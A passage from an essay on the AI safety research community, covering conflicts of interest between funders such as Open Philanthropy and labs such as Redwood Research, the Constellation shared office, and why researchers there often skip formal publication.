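Omega's conflict-of-interest charge is easier to assess because it rests mostly on positions and relationships that people could confirm or deny. Besides the Open Philanthropy staff in the building and Holden Karnofsky's seat on Redwood's board, Omega reported that two of Redwood's leaders had current or past relationships with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and that a board member was married to another. Omega suspected that these ties had helped Redwood, a young laboratory with little track record, get very large grants.

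The marriage and the board seat didn't depend on the office, but Constellation added daily contact, which let grantmakers watch Redwood's work as it happened. One reader defended the board seat as normal and responsible because it lets a funder monitor how its money is used, and recalled that FTX's investors had been criticised for having no such oversight.

Thomas's reply to Omega gives an example of how closeness can help a funder spot problems. He wrote that Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, had warned him more than once about growing before Redwood knew clearly what kind of research it wanted to produce. A distant funder reading an annual report might never have spotted the problem. But Thomas kept expanding Redwood despite the warnings, which he later concluded was wrong, and Open Philanthropy remained its main funder.

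A laboratory near a funder can also gain without favouritism. Suppose two laboratories do equally good work, but a grantmaker sees one every day and knows the other only from two papers. A careful grantmaker will be surer about the first and may reasonably give it more money, or give it sooner. Keeping grantmakers out of decisions about their spouses and former partners would not remove this advantage. That would require the second laboratory to become better known, or the funder to spend more time looking at it.

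Omega offered some evidence that good researchers elsewhere had missed out on funding. Neel Nanda had named three academics he thought did good work on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. As far as Omega knew, Open Philanthropy had funded only one of them, David Bau, and had given him far less than it gave Redwood. Omega admitted that the other two might not have needed more money, or that Open Philanthropy might have considered them and declined. Omega thought the funder's preference for certain research agendas could also explain the difference.

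Being close to a funder is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting a grant. Open Philanthropy paid to launch Stuart Russell's university centre in 2016, years before Constellation existed, and it stopped funding Lightcone, whose staff it knew well. Showing that the office itself made a difference would require comparing organisations' funding before and after they moved in with that of similar organisations that stayed away, and no such comparison is known.

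The personal ties were still close in late 2025. Transformer reported that funders and researchers in the field live and work "in the same handful of buildings". Its example was METR, which started as a project of Christiano's ARC and hired people who had worked for Coefficient Giving. Christiano is married to a senior adviser on AI at Coefficient Giving. Most of the people Transformer spoke to thought that people generally handled such tensions in good faith, but the article concluded that these tensions at least look like conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so Transformer had little to gain by exaggerating this.

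Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team, told Transformer that he can just message someone he already knows, while a stranger is "literally a random person from the internet" whom he has to vet. Altair wasn't giving out Coefficient Giving's money, but a busy grantmaker faces the same problem. Formal rules do little about it. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that friendships are often a bigger conflict of interest than money, and a friendship formed over years of lunches is much harder to declare than a marriage or a shareholding.

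### Talk in place of papers

Omega argued that a laboratory has less reason to publish when its funder already knows its work, and Redwood's reply partly supports this. Redwood told Omega that its most important work was causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of what a neural network computes. At the time, causal scrubbing was available only as posts on the Alignment Forum.

Researchers disagreed about whether writing a formal paper was worth the effort. One of them, evidently Nanda, thought that aiming for an academic publication took more than the 10 to 20 per cent of a project that Omega had estimated, and that most academic interpretability research had little bearing on safety. He wanted Redwood to publish formally only when an employee was keen to do so. An Omega contributor replied that the extra work usually made results clearer and more rigorous, and estimated the wasted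 part at no more than 5 per cent. The contributor cited Nanda's paper on "grokking", in which a model suddenly learns a general rule after memorising its training data, which was much more detailed than his original blog post.

Omega was less sure how much outsiders were missing. Some Redwood staff said that important insights had never been shared outside the office, but Omega's reviewers thought the unpublished work they had seen was generally weaker than the published work. If so, Redwood may have held much of it back because it was weaker.

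David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has heard safety researchers outside universities give three reasons for not publishing in the usual venues: they are too busy, they don't know how to write machine learning papers, or the people they want to reach are already their colleagues. Transformer quotes the third reason as "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." That reason is more likely to apply in an office that brings together most of a researcher's intended readers. The other two would apply equally to someone working alone.

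Speed is another reason safety researchers neglect journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Machine learning researchers in general now post papers online before peer review. The offices therefore can't be the main reason, though they may have made it easier for a group like Redwood to write nothing at all.

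The habit seems to have weakened. A reader who thought Transformer's article one-sided replied that most MATS participants publish at a main conference, and that those who don't are doing work academics find uninteresting. The reader gave no figures, but Constellation now promotes papers by people who met there, and programmes competing for applicants and grants need results they can show to outsiders.

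In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations in some depth. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers with an independent check could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie coded the papers alone and is proposing a code of practice that would require such checks, so he has an incentive to find them absent. He also didn't code mainstream machine learning papers for comparison, or separate researchers in shared offices from the rest.

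His result does point to a limit of informal review, which is that outside readers can't tell how rigorous it was. A colleague at Constellation may have found a serious flaw in an experiment over lunch and persuaded the researchers to run it again, or may have been a friend who politely agreed with them.

### The case for a closed room

Aog argues that closed groups, including those with their own offices, protect against deference. People who share basic assumptions can work out what follows from them without having to justify them to sceptics. For example, researchers trying to use AI models to help supervise other models can compare methods without first arguing about whether the approach can work. People in such groups also feel freer to suggest ideas that would sound odd to outsiders.

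This is almost the reverse of Omega's complaint, and both may be right about different people. A group protects its members from outside opinion, but it can leave them more exposed to the opinions of its own leaders. Aog's remedy is more groups with different assumptions, which favors several offices over one dominant one. Not everyone agreed. One reply called instead for better ways to discover ideas that only isolated people are talking about. Another recalled that Epoch, which aog had held up as a model of independence, had met a prediction of early AGI with something closer to disgust than curiosity. Someone from Epoch disputed this and asked for examples.

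Constellation argues more simply, in its profile on a jobs site, that people who see each other continuously, not just at occasional conferences, come to trust one another and share more. Trust is especially useful with employees of AI companies. A former OpenAI researcher described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. Researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to pass this review. Staff whose company won't let them publish a doubt may still mention it to someone they know, and private conversation then adds to the published record instead of replacing it.

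Constellation has built events around this kind of contact. It held a second Unsupervised Learning day, by invitation, for researchers from the leading AI companies and "some independent research orgs". The day included talks, one-to-one meetings and space to relax, and guests could encourage acquaintances to request a place. The guest list makes sense if the aim was for company researchers to speak freely with people who work on the same problems. But Constellation did not list university researchers among the intended guests, and someone with no friends on the list would have had to find the event page on their own.
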